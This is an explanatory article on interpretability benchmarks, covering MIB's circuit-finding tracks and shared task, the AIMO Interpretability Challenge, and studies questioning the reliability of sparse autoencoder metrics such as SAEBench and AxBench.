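Interpretability researchers began competing on a shared benchmark in 2025, when the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) appeared. Its scores show that newer circuit-finding methods beat older ones on the same data, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone understands language models better. By September 2026, the top method on the MIB leaderboard found circuits that behave very differently from the full models. A second competition, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, scores methods on how well they predict whether a model that solved a maths problem will still solve it after someone changes the problem.

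### Tracks, tasks and models

Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues created MIB so that researchers who had been working on different tasks and models could compare their methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes MIB's two tracks. In the circuit localisation track, a method has to find the parts of a language model that carry out a task. In the causal variable localisation track, it has to find where a model stores an intermediate quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

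| Task | What the model has to do | Test examples (public / private) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | 1,000 / 1,000 per operation |
| Multiple choice | Pick the letter for an object's colour, which the prompt gives | 50 / 50 |
| ARC | Answer school science questions | 1,188 / 1,188 easy, 586 / 586 hard |
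| RAVEL (second track only) | Give a city's country, continent or language | 1,000 |

The four models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The organisers pair a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, because a model that can't do a task has no circuit for it worth finding.

Every example comes with a counterfactual, a similar input with a different correct answer. If John gives an apple to Mary in the original sentence, Mary might give it to John in the counterfactual. In activation patching, researchers run the model on both, then rerun the original while overwriting part of the model's internal activity with activity from the counterfactual run. To test a circuit, they overwrite all the activity outside it.

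MIB follows the common task framework closely. Teams develop their methods on public data and upload their circuits, which the organisers score on a private test set. For the task with names, the private sentences use names and objects that don't occur in the public ones.

### Two scores for a circuit

A team submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. Alternatively, it submits an importance score for every connection, and the organisers build the nine circuits from those. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

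f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with all activity overwritten. The quantity m is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the counterfactual's answer. It is a difference between two logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next words.

MIB sums up the faithfulness of circuits of all sizes in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

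where k is the circuit's share of the model and runs from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

Suppose the full model scores the right answer 3 higher than the wrong one, and the empty circuit scores it 2 lower. Method A's circuit with 10% of the connections scores the right answer 1 higher, so f = (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Method B's circuit of the same size scores it 5 higher, so f = 1.4. In this simplified version, the areas cover only sizes from 10% to 100%, with straight lines between the points.

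| Method | f at 10% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| B | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.43 | 0.53 |

B scores better on CPR and worse on CMD. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because models contain components that lower the score of the right answer. GPT-2, for example, has some that lower the score of the correct name, so a circuit without them gives that name a larger lead than the full model does. Logit differences have no upper limit, so neither does CPR. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find the parts that help a model do well, and CMD to explain what the model does, including when it does something undesirable.

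### Which methods did best

The most direct way to rank connections is to overwrite each one in turn and measure the effect, but this takes a separate run per connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a,

where a is the activity a connection carries on the original input, a′ is its activity on the counterfactual, and ∂m/∂a is how fast the model's preference changes with that activity. The estimate is accurate only if the preference changes along a straight line between the two. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points on the way.

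In Arad and colleagues' results, the main version of EAP-IG beat plain EAP on CPR in all 11 combinations of model and task, by margins ranging from 1.05 against 1.00 to 1.63 against 0.26. Methods that rank whole components instead of connections were less reliable. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25, because f has to climb from 0 to 1 between half the model and all of it, which adds a triangle of area ½ × 0.5 × 1. The simplest component-ranking method was hardly better than chance in seven of the 11 combinations, scoring between 0.26 and 0.30.

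Faithfulness is a proxy, since nobody knows the true circuits in these four models. MIB therefore also includes a model from InterpBench, a set of small transformers that Rohan Gupta and colleagues trained to contain circuits they had chosen in advance. They planted a circuit like this:

1. They wrote a short program for a task and assigned each of its steps to particular components of the network.
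2. They trained the network to give the same outputs as the program.
3. During training they also swapped in the value of one step from a second input, both in the program and in the matching component, and penalised the network if the two outputs then differed.
4. They did the same with components outside the plan, and penalised any change in the output.

The third step makes the chosen components perform the chosen functions, and the fourth stops the rest of the network from contributing. Researchers can then score a method by how often it ranks a connection in the planted circuit above one outside it.

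The methods ranked differently on this test, and the one with the best overall CPR wasn't the best at finding a circuit whose location was known. The main version of EAP-IG scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP at 0.73, while a second version of EAP-IG scored 0.81. A version of EAP that replaces activity with its average scored 0.78, although its CPR on GPT-2 was only 0.29. One planted circuit is little evidence, and researchers dispute how closely such circuits resemble natural ones.

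### Finding a variable inside a model

The second track starts with a hypothesis about the steps a model goes through, such as carrying a 1 in addition. Adding 18 and 24 requires a carry, but adding 12 and 13 does not. If a researcher copies the carry from the first sum into the second, a model that adds as people do on paper should answer 35 instead of 25. A method proposes where in the model the carry is, and the organisers do the copying there. The method's score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

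Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best among the methods tested in MIB. It uses example pairs to learn a rotation of the model's activity that puts the variable into a few dimensions. Another method learns a mask that selects the relevant units from a fixed set, either raw neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Comparing results for the two sets directly tests whether SAE features are better units than neurons, as SAE developers hoped.

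Arad and colleagues' tables contain 12 comparisons between SAE features and neurons. Averaged over the model's layers, neurons scored higher in all 12, by between 1 and 12 points. For the carry in Llama, neurons got 47% and SAE features 38%. When only the best layer is counted, SAE features led in three of the 12, each by one point. The SAEs may have lost to DAS because their developers hadn't trained them with these tasks in mind, but nobody had trained the neurons to be good units either. Two other benchmarks, SAEBench and AxBench, test SAEs on more kinds of tasks.

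### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition. The call for entries, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), gave teams eleven weeks, until 1 August, and did not require them to cover every model and task. Four teams submitted ten methods, eight of them for locating circuits.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, a main title that every team's report shares. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that EAP and two versions of EAP-IG give to each connection. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections it can remove. A hybrid averages the sequential ensemble's scores with the three sets used in the parallel ensemble.

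In their paper *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the existing scores for connections but changed how to build a circuit from them. Some connections help on certain examples and hurt on others, so they resampled the training data and dropped connections whose scores didn't have a stable sign. They also replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an optimisation that chooses all the connections together. Their methods beat the standard selection in almost all the settings they tried. Two of the competition's organisers were on this team. The third team, Nicolò Brunello and colleagues, scored entire paths from input to output.

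The size of the gains depends on which baseline scores one uses. Arad and colleagues report CPR scores for EAP-IG of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16 on the three combinations that all the circuit teams entered, and label them as private-test results. Mondorf and colleagues list the same numbers as public-test scores and report private-test scores of 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15. The table below uses Mondorf and colleagues' private-test scores because the competition scored entries on the private test.

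| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (earlier method) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Better edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The hybrid raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83, mostly because of gains on GPT-2. The parallel ensemble was clearly worse than EAP-IG on multiple choice, and path scoring did well on GPT-2 but very poorly on Qwen. The edge-selection method did not improve on EAP-IG here, though it beat the public-test baseline in seven of the nine combinations for which it was submitted.

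The multiple-choice scores are also very noisy because the test has only 50 questions. The parallel and sequential ensembles tied at 0.99 on the 50 public questions but differed by 0.37 on the 50 private ones, so the hybrid's lead of 0.04 over EAP-IG is too small to be meaningful.

None of the ensembles improved on EAP-IG's average CMD of 0.03. The hybrid matched it, and the other two scored 0.04. EAP-IG's circuits already behaved so much like the full models that there was little left to gain. Nikankin and colleagues' method had one outlying CMD score, 0.45 on multiple choice with Llama, where EAP-IG scored 0.14. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won, because the best one depended on the metric. The planted-circuit column in the table is blank for every new entry, so the competition didn't show whether any of them finds a known circuit more accurately.

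The other track had a single team, mostly the same people as the ensemble team. They extended DAS by adding nonlinear steps during training. On questions about cities, their simpler version raised the average score on Llama from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. On the carry it scored 53%, a point below DAS. Arad and colleagues warn about the more powerful version because a flexible enough nonlinear method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use, by learning to compute it itself. They want further controls before anyone treats these scores as discoveries about the model.

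### Later entries

The MIB leaderboard stayed open, and other researchers now use the benchmark as a common test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a new way of computing gradients by changing only that step in MIB's baseline methods. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) added a curvature correction to EAP's linear estimate, and the corrected method beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings. Shared code and data made these comparisons easy, as Donoho would have predicted.

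The largest jump came in September 2026, when Arora and colleagues' method, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), averaged a CPR of 5.6 on the private test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a score for each connection. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, overwrites most of the activity outside the top-scoring connections, and adjusts the scores to strengthen the model's preference for the right answer. Over many steps, this maximises the average preference across all circuit sizes, which is nearly the definition of CPR. Developers of statistical translation systems similarly tuned them to raise BLEU.

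A circuit that reproduced the full model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1. A score of 5.6 means that, measured from the empty circuit, MAttr's circuits favored the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full models did. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR and also note that large circuits dominate the score, since sizes from 10% to 100% make up nine tenths of the range. They therefore added a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit still favors the right answer and gives small circuits more weight.

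A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared MAttr's published circuits with those of its own method, JuntaLearner, on all 12 of MIB's public tests, using circuits made of whole components. MAttr had the higher CPR, but most of its lead came from overshooting the full model. On CMD, where lower is better, JuntaLearner averaged about 0.24 and MAttr 0.92. A random ordering of connections scores about 0.7 in the shared task's table. That comparison is loose, because the random circuits consisted of connections rather than whole components, but it suggests that MAttr's circuits resembled the full models no better than random ones did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues were judging a rival method, but they acknowledge that MAttr's circuits recovered the right answers at smaller sizes than JuntaLearner's.

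They also show that faithfulness, even without overshoot, measures only whether a circuit is enough for a task, not whether the model needs it. GPT-2 has backup components that take over when the main ones stop working. Disabling the main components for the names task therefore had little effect (0.14), and disabling the backups seemed to matter more (0.74). When later components were held fixed so that they couldn't compensate, disabling the main ones had the larger effect, at 1.16 against 0.60.

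Disabling a circuit can also damage unrelated tasks. For four of five tasks tested on the model Qwen3, disabling the components that one version of EAP-IG ranked highest hurt the intended task about as much as disabling those chosen by the best methods. But for three of the five, it hurt the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one. Those components were probably ones that many tasks use, and a high faithfulness score would not have revealed this.

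### Progress in methods or in knowledge of models

MIB reported that its results increased confidence that the field had made real progress. This is fair for methods, since EAP-IG, a later refinement of EAP, had the higher CPR in every combination. By 2025 researchers could confirm such an improvement on shared data instead of relying on each paper's choice of examples. The shared task's gains were smaller and less certain, and MAttr's record depends on which of MIB's two scores one trusts.

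The results add much less new knowledge about language models. A circuit in the first track is a list of connections, and neither CPR nor CMD depends on anyone working out what those connections do, so a team could win without examining any of them. The names task is also among the most studied in the field, which makes it a good test of methods but an unlikely source of surprising findings.

The second track comes closer, because it tests a claim about how a model works. In Llama's best layer, interventions using DAS had the predicted effect 100% of the time for the chosen answer in multiple-choice questions, 91% for the position of the right answer, and only 65% for the carry in addition. DAS may have failed to find the carry, or Llama may not add the way children learn to at school. The score can't distinguish a weak method from a false hypothesis, so finding out which it was requires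 further study of the model.

### Predicting whether an answer will survive

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge avoids scoring circuits altogether. It grew out of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for models that solve olympiad-style problems. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, start from the observation that a correct answer doesn't reveal whether a model reasoned soundly or used a shortcut. A participant's program receives a problem X, a model M that solves it, and a type of change Δ. It has to output

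- 0 if M gets most of the changed versions wrong,
- 1 otherwise.

The organisers determine the right answers by testing the models on many altered versions of each problem, and they leave out unclear cases. Mathematicians wrote the solution to each problem as a short program. For example, the solution to one geometry problem is a function of a triangle's three side lengths, so changing the lengths produces a new problem with a known answer. Other changes reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant facts or typos, or remove a necessary premise, in which case the correct response is that no solution exists.

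| Model | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Adversarial edits by experts | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | No solution exists | 100% | 10% |

Each row is a single problem the organisers picked as an example, so the table shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

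The organisers planned 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, with 150 for training and 30 for the private test. With at least eight models, this gives roughly 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Submissions run on the organisers' servers without internet access. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, for methods that need a lot of computing power, such as SAEs.

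Štefánik and colleagues tried two baseline methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity at the end of the problem, predicted robustness with 58.4% accuracy. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers call this evidence that the task is feasible, but the margins of error were 7.5 points for the probe and 10.1 for the other classifier, so the probe's result is weak evidence that it beats guessing. They scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for later that month.

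Small leads on that leaderboard will need to be interpreted carefully. A method with 70% accuracy on 240 independent cases would have a standard error of about three points. But the cases aren't independent, since they come from only 30 problems. If all eight models always did the same thing on a given problem, the standard error would be about eight points.

The rules also let teams use token probabilities and other statistics that don't require examining the model's internals. The stronger baseline suggests that a program could win by measuring only the model's uncertainty. Such a program would be useful to someone choosing a model, but it wouldn't explain why one model's solution is fragile and another's is sound.

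### Judging interpretability by the actions it enables

Orgad and colleagues, who include Fazl Barez of the AIMO challenge's advisory board, think interpretability should serve decisions such as which model to trust. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They rate such work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well someone has tested that action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low on both criteria, while methods for editing facts in a model, which build on findings about where models store facts, rate high.

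Their main complaint is that researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. They want comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, which often beat interpretability methods at steering models in AxBench. The weak baselines in document retrieval research support their case. They also want findings to carry over to other models and larger scales, and interventions to leave unrelated abilities intact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measure of damage to other tasks is a step towards this last goal.

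By these standards, MIB tests tools but doesn't directly test whether they are useful in practice. Orgad and colleagues welcome it for allowing comparisons, but they also write that a developer fixing a fault needs to know something more specific than that two layers interact. For explanations meant for people, they propose measuring whether users make better decisions with them, and they cite work suggesting that explanations don't reliably help.

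Orgad and colleagues answer three objections. First, David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research because nobody knows yet which techniques will be useful. They reply that they want actionability as a yardstick and don't require every paper to meet it. The second objection is that safety is the only action that matters, and that using interpretability to improve performance could do harm by making models more capable. They reply that both goals serve the people who use AI, though this doesn't really address the worry about harm. The third is that interpretability may never beat simpler methods. They concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence, but argue that the field is too young to dismiss.

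Bau's objection is the most serious for anyone designing a competition, and one of Orgad and colleagues' own examples supports it. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described some layers of language models as a kind of memory that stores values under keys. They recommended no particular action, so their paper would have scored close to zero for actionability that year. Researchers later used the idea to build methods for editing the facts stored in a model.

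## Sparse autoencoders: can the benchmark detect small gains?

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is the part of interpretability that most resembles benchmark-driven machine learning. Developers publish new designs every few months, most of them small changes to earlier ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gave developers a shared set of tests, but Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that most of these tests are too noisy to distinguish similar designs. On two of them, an SAE's score can fall as it trains. Larger differences are easier to detect, and SAEs mostly did worse in comparisons with simpler methods. Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority in 2025.

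### How SAE designs compete

An SAE has two halves. The encoder works out how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder adds up the active features' directions to rebuild the model's original activity. Designs since the basic version have mostly changed how the SAE decides which features to use:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others.
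- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and ignores any activity below it.
- Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller SAEs nested inside larger ones, and each has to rebuild the activity by itself.

Developers published at least seven sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs between October 2023 and December 2024. They usually judged a design by how accurately it reconstructed the model's activity with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues explain that this measure can mislead, because an SAE with unlimited features could give every possible input its own feature. It would then reconstruct everything perfectly with one feature active at a time, but nobody would learn anything about the model from it.

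Sparsity can also distort features. If one feature stands for "pig" and another for "mammal", the SAE activates fewer features by leaving "mammal" off whenever "pig" is on. The "mammal" feature then means "mammal, except pigs". Karvonen and colleagues call this problem "feature absorption" and measure it in SAEBench, along with seven other properties.

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's rebuilt activity replaces the original |
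| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict when it will be active |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features identify a concept, such as a text's language |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature stays off because a narrower one covers the case |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some features alters one fact about a city, such as its country, but not others |
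| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's features harms only that concept's classifier |

SCR and TPP matter most for what follows. For SCR, suppose a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. It can rely on gender alone, so it is only 60% accurate on balanced data, where a properly trained classifier reaches 90%. Researchers remove the N features most associated with gender. If accuracy rises to 75%, half the gap has closed and the SCR score is 0.5. For TPP, they remove the N features that matter most to the nurse classifier. If its accuracy falls by 20 points and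 the accuracy of the other professions' classifiers falls by 3, the score is the difference, 0.17.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same data in the same order, which avoids the unfair comparisons common in metric learning. When few features were active, BatchTopK reconstructed activations best and Matryoshka ranked in the lower half. But Matryoshka led on five of the eight metrics, so better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on other metrics. Those five include SCR and TPP, which Chanin now advises against using.

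### Scoring one SAE five times

David Chanin helped write SAEBench and contributed its absorption metric. His audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes, a larger version of sparse probing that SAEBench added later. It omits unlearning, and it omits absorption because that metric diagnoses a single fault.

Most of these metrics involve random choices, such as which texts to sample. Chanin took one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and scored it five times with different random seeds. Because the SAE was the same each time, any spread in its scores is noise.

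The spread determines how far apart two SAEs must score before the difference means anything. If one run's score has variance σ², the difference between two independent runs has variance 2σ², and so a standard deviation of σ√2. With σ known exactly, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ, to be significant at the usual 5% level. But Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs. Statisticians allow for this by replacing 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution, which for five runs is 2.776. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

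Δ = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

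On sae-probes, a new SAE that scores 0.81 against an old one's 0.80 has a reliable lead, because the gap is larger than the required 0.008. On SCR with 500 features removed, a 20% improvement from 0.35 to 0.42 could easily be due to chance. On TPP with 50 features removed, a new SAE would have to nearly double the old one's score to have a reliable lead.

Averaging five runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 1.5s by Chanin's formula, or 0.03 for SCR with 500 features removed. (His text gives 1.0s, which doesn't match the formula.) The threshold also depends on the SAE. For one trained on GPT-2, the same SCR setting had a standard deviation of 0.060, so the threshold is 0.24, which is higher than the SAE's average score of 0.22.

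### Checking scores against known features

A metric can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Machine translation researchers could check their metrics against the judgments of bilingual readers, but sparse autoencoder researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check against. Chanin therefore used artificial data from SynthSAEBench, which he had also helped create. It generates activations by adding up some of 16,384 known features. Some of these features are arranged in hierarchies, where a narrow feature can be active only when its parent is.

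He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data, each with room for 4,096 features. He then ranked the SAEs by how closely their directions matched the true ones, and compared this ranking with the ranking from each metric. The table shows the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

| Metric | 10 features removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
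| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on concepts the SAEs had room to learn. But on single-feature concepts, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 features, although their true quality varied widely. ImageNet had the same problem in its last years.

SCR with 10 features removed scored a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, despite doing fairly well in the table. Chanin built the perfect SAE so that its features were exactly the first 4,096 true ones. A developer choosing the SAE with the highest SCR score would therefore have picked an imperfect one. On three altered versions of the artificial data, the correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Those checks used only five trained SAEs each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

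Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so neither could be tested this way. The result for the others also depends on how well the artificial data imitates a language model.

The noisier metrics did better on another of Chanin's checks. He shuffled the decoder of a real SAE so that its features pointed in the wrong directions. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because they use only the encoder. SCR fell from 0.21 to zero, TPP from 0.05 to almost zero, and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29. If developers drop SCR and TPP, as Chanin recommends, RAVEL will be the only one of these six metrics left that can detect a broken decoder, and SAEBench's version of it works with only one model, Gemma 2 2B.

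### Telling SAEs apart during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them at 28 points during training. A sensible metric should mostly rise as an SAE learns. TPP fell on all four SAEs with 50 or more features removed. SCR fell on the BatchTopK SAEs at every setting, including the standard 10 features, and on the Matryoshka SAEs with 50 or more removed. A developer using those settings would conclude that training makes SAEs worse.

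Changing the number of removed features doesn't fix TPP. With 10 removed, its score rises during training but is unrelated to quality on the artificial data. With 500 removed, the score tracks quality on that data but falls during training.

The hardest test imitated what developers do in practice. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one minor setting, the number of nested sizes used at each training step, and repeated each from three random starting points. He then split the variation in each metric's scores into parts:

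share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_snapshot).

V_variant is the variation between the four designs' average scores, V_seed is the variation between training runs of the same design, and V_snapshot is the variation between checkpoints within a run. The share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than 0.1% of 5,000 simulations of pure noise, so he used 0.20 as the threshold for a reliable difference.

Only seven of 34 metrics met that threshold, counting different settings of the same metric separately. Four of the seven measure basic reconstruction, which developers already measured before SAEBench. The others were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five, and one of RAVEL's scores. For ordinary sparse probing with one feature, the design accounted for 5% of the variation in scores and the random starting point for 71%. If each design were trained only once, the highest score would mostly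 reflect a lucky starting point.

The four designs may be equally good, so this doesn't prove that the metrics missed a real improvement. The designs differ in some way, because their order on the reconstruction metrics was the same from all three starting points, but nobody knows whether one has better features. The metrics' rankings of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar SAEs.

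Chanin sees this as a direct threat to cumulative progress. Developers build on whichever variant scored best. "When the proxies rank SAEs reliably," he writes, "this loop compounds into real progress." When they don't, developers build on variants that aren't better and overlook ones that are. He still considers the problem solvable. His main evidence is sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of the five in ordinary sparse probing and tunes its classifiers more carefully. It was the most reliable metric he tested, and he thinks more varied datasets would improve the others too.

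### Stable averages, unstable features

Automated interpretability did well in the reseeding test, with a threshold of only 0.016. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that its scores are much less reliable for comparing SAEs across papers. In automated interpretability, one language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Another model uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. Researchers have to choose a collection of texts, draw examples from it, and choose a wording and a model to write the descriptions.

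They varied each of these choices for two language models and four scoring methods, and also compared three SAE designs. In every case, the choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design did. In one case, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. The design accounted for at most 11%, in a case where the choice of text collection accounted for 50%. Some of the effect of text collection may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also shifted between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is weaker.

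Chanin's low noise figure is compatible with these results because he averaged over 1,000 features and kept the rest of the method fixed. An average can stay stable even when the scores of individual features change a lot. With one scoring method, the average on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Yet the ten features that scored highest on one draw of examples overlapped with the top ten on another draw about as much as expected by chance. This instability matters because researchers who steer a model or trace a circuit usually need particular features.

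### Partly random SAEs

Low noise is also of little use if almost anything scores well on a metric. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some parts fixed at or kept close to random values. In one version the decoder's directions were fixed, in another the encoder's were, and in a third the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

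| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Activity explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If these scores measured how well an SAE had found the model's own features, fully trained SAEs should have scored much higher. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the scores can't establish that an SAE has learned anything meaningful.

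All three "random" versions still learned something, though, and the third, which matched full training on interpretability, could learn a lot. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point. For comparison, two unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activity typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Chanin's audit also included an SAE with entirely random weights, which did clearly worse than the trained one on all six metrics, scoring 0.69 against 0.79 on automated interpretability and 0.29 against 0.70 on RAVEL. So SAEBench can distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one, but grading the SAEs in between is difficult.

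Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is more damaging to the reconstruction metrics, which separated similar SAEs best in Chanin's audit. They generated activity from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and trained SAEs of four designs on it. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activity, so reconstruction did not distinguish them, even though TopK had found 43% of the true features and the other three between 7% and 9%.

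Better metrics may be possible where people can label the concepts in advance. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features from SAEs trained on image models to attributes that people had marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly. They made pairs of images that differed in one attribute and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. Of the scores they tested, only their own reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. However, they were testing their own proposal, and the method covers only concepts that someone has already labelled.

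### SAEs against simpler methods

Several groups have compared SAEs with methods from outside the SAE family, which Orgad and colleagues want all interpretability researchers to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested two uses, steering a model towards a concept and detecting the concept in text. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, using the published descriptions of SAE features as their list. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The three ratings a, b and c combine as

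score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

which is zero if any of them is zero. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore gets nothing. For detection, the score is the chance that a method rates a text containing the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing gets 0.5.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
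| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the model's activity on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAEs at both tasks, and even a classifier that counted words was far better than the SAEs at detection. These gaps are too large for noise to explain.

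The SAEs' low scores are partly due to bad labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Language models wrote the feature descriptions, which often covered single words and missed broader ideas. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The comparison was also uneven, because the simple methods learned from 144 examples of each concept and the ordinary SAEs from none.

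Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, gave SAEs a better chance to show a benefit. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as spotting ungrammatical sentences or front-page headlines, and trained classifiers on either SAE features or the model's raw activations. To measure what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each task and scored it on fresh test data. They did this twice, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without.

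With plenty of data, the SAE option was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAEs also brought no gain with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where they might have been expected to help more. They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French.

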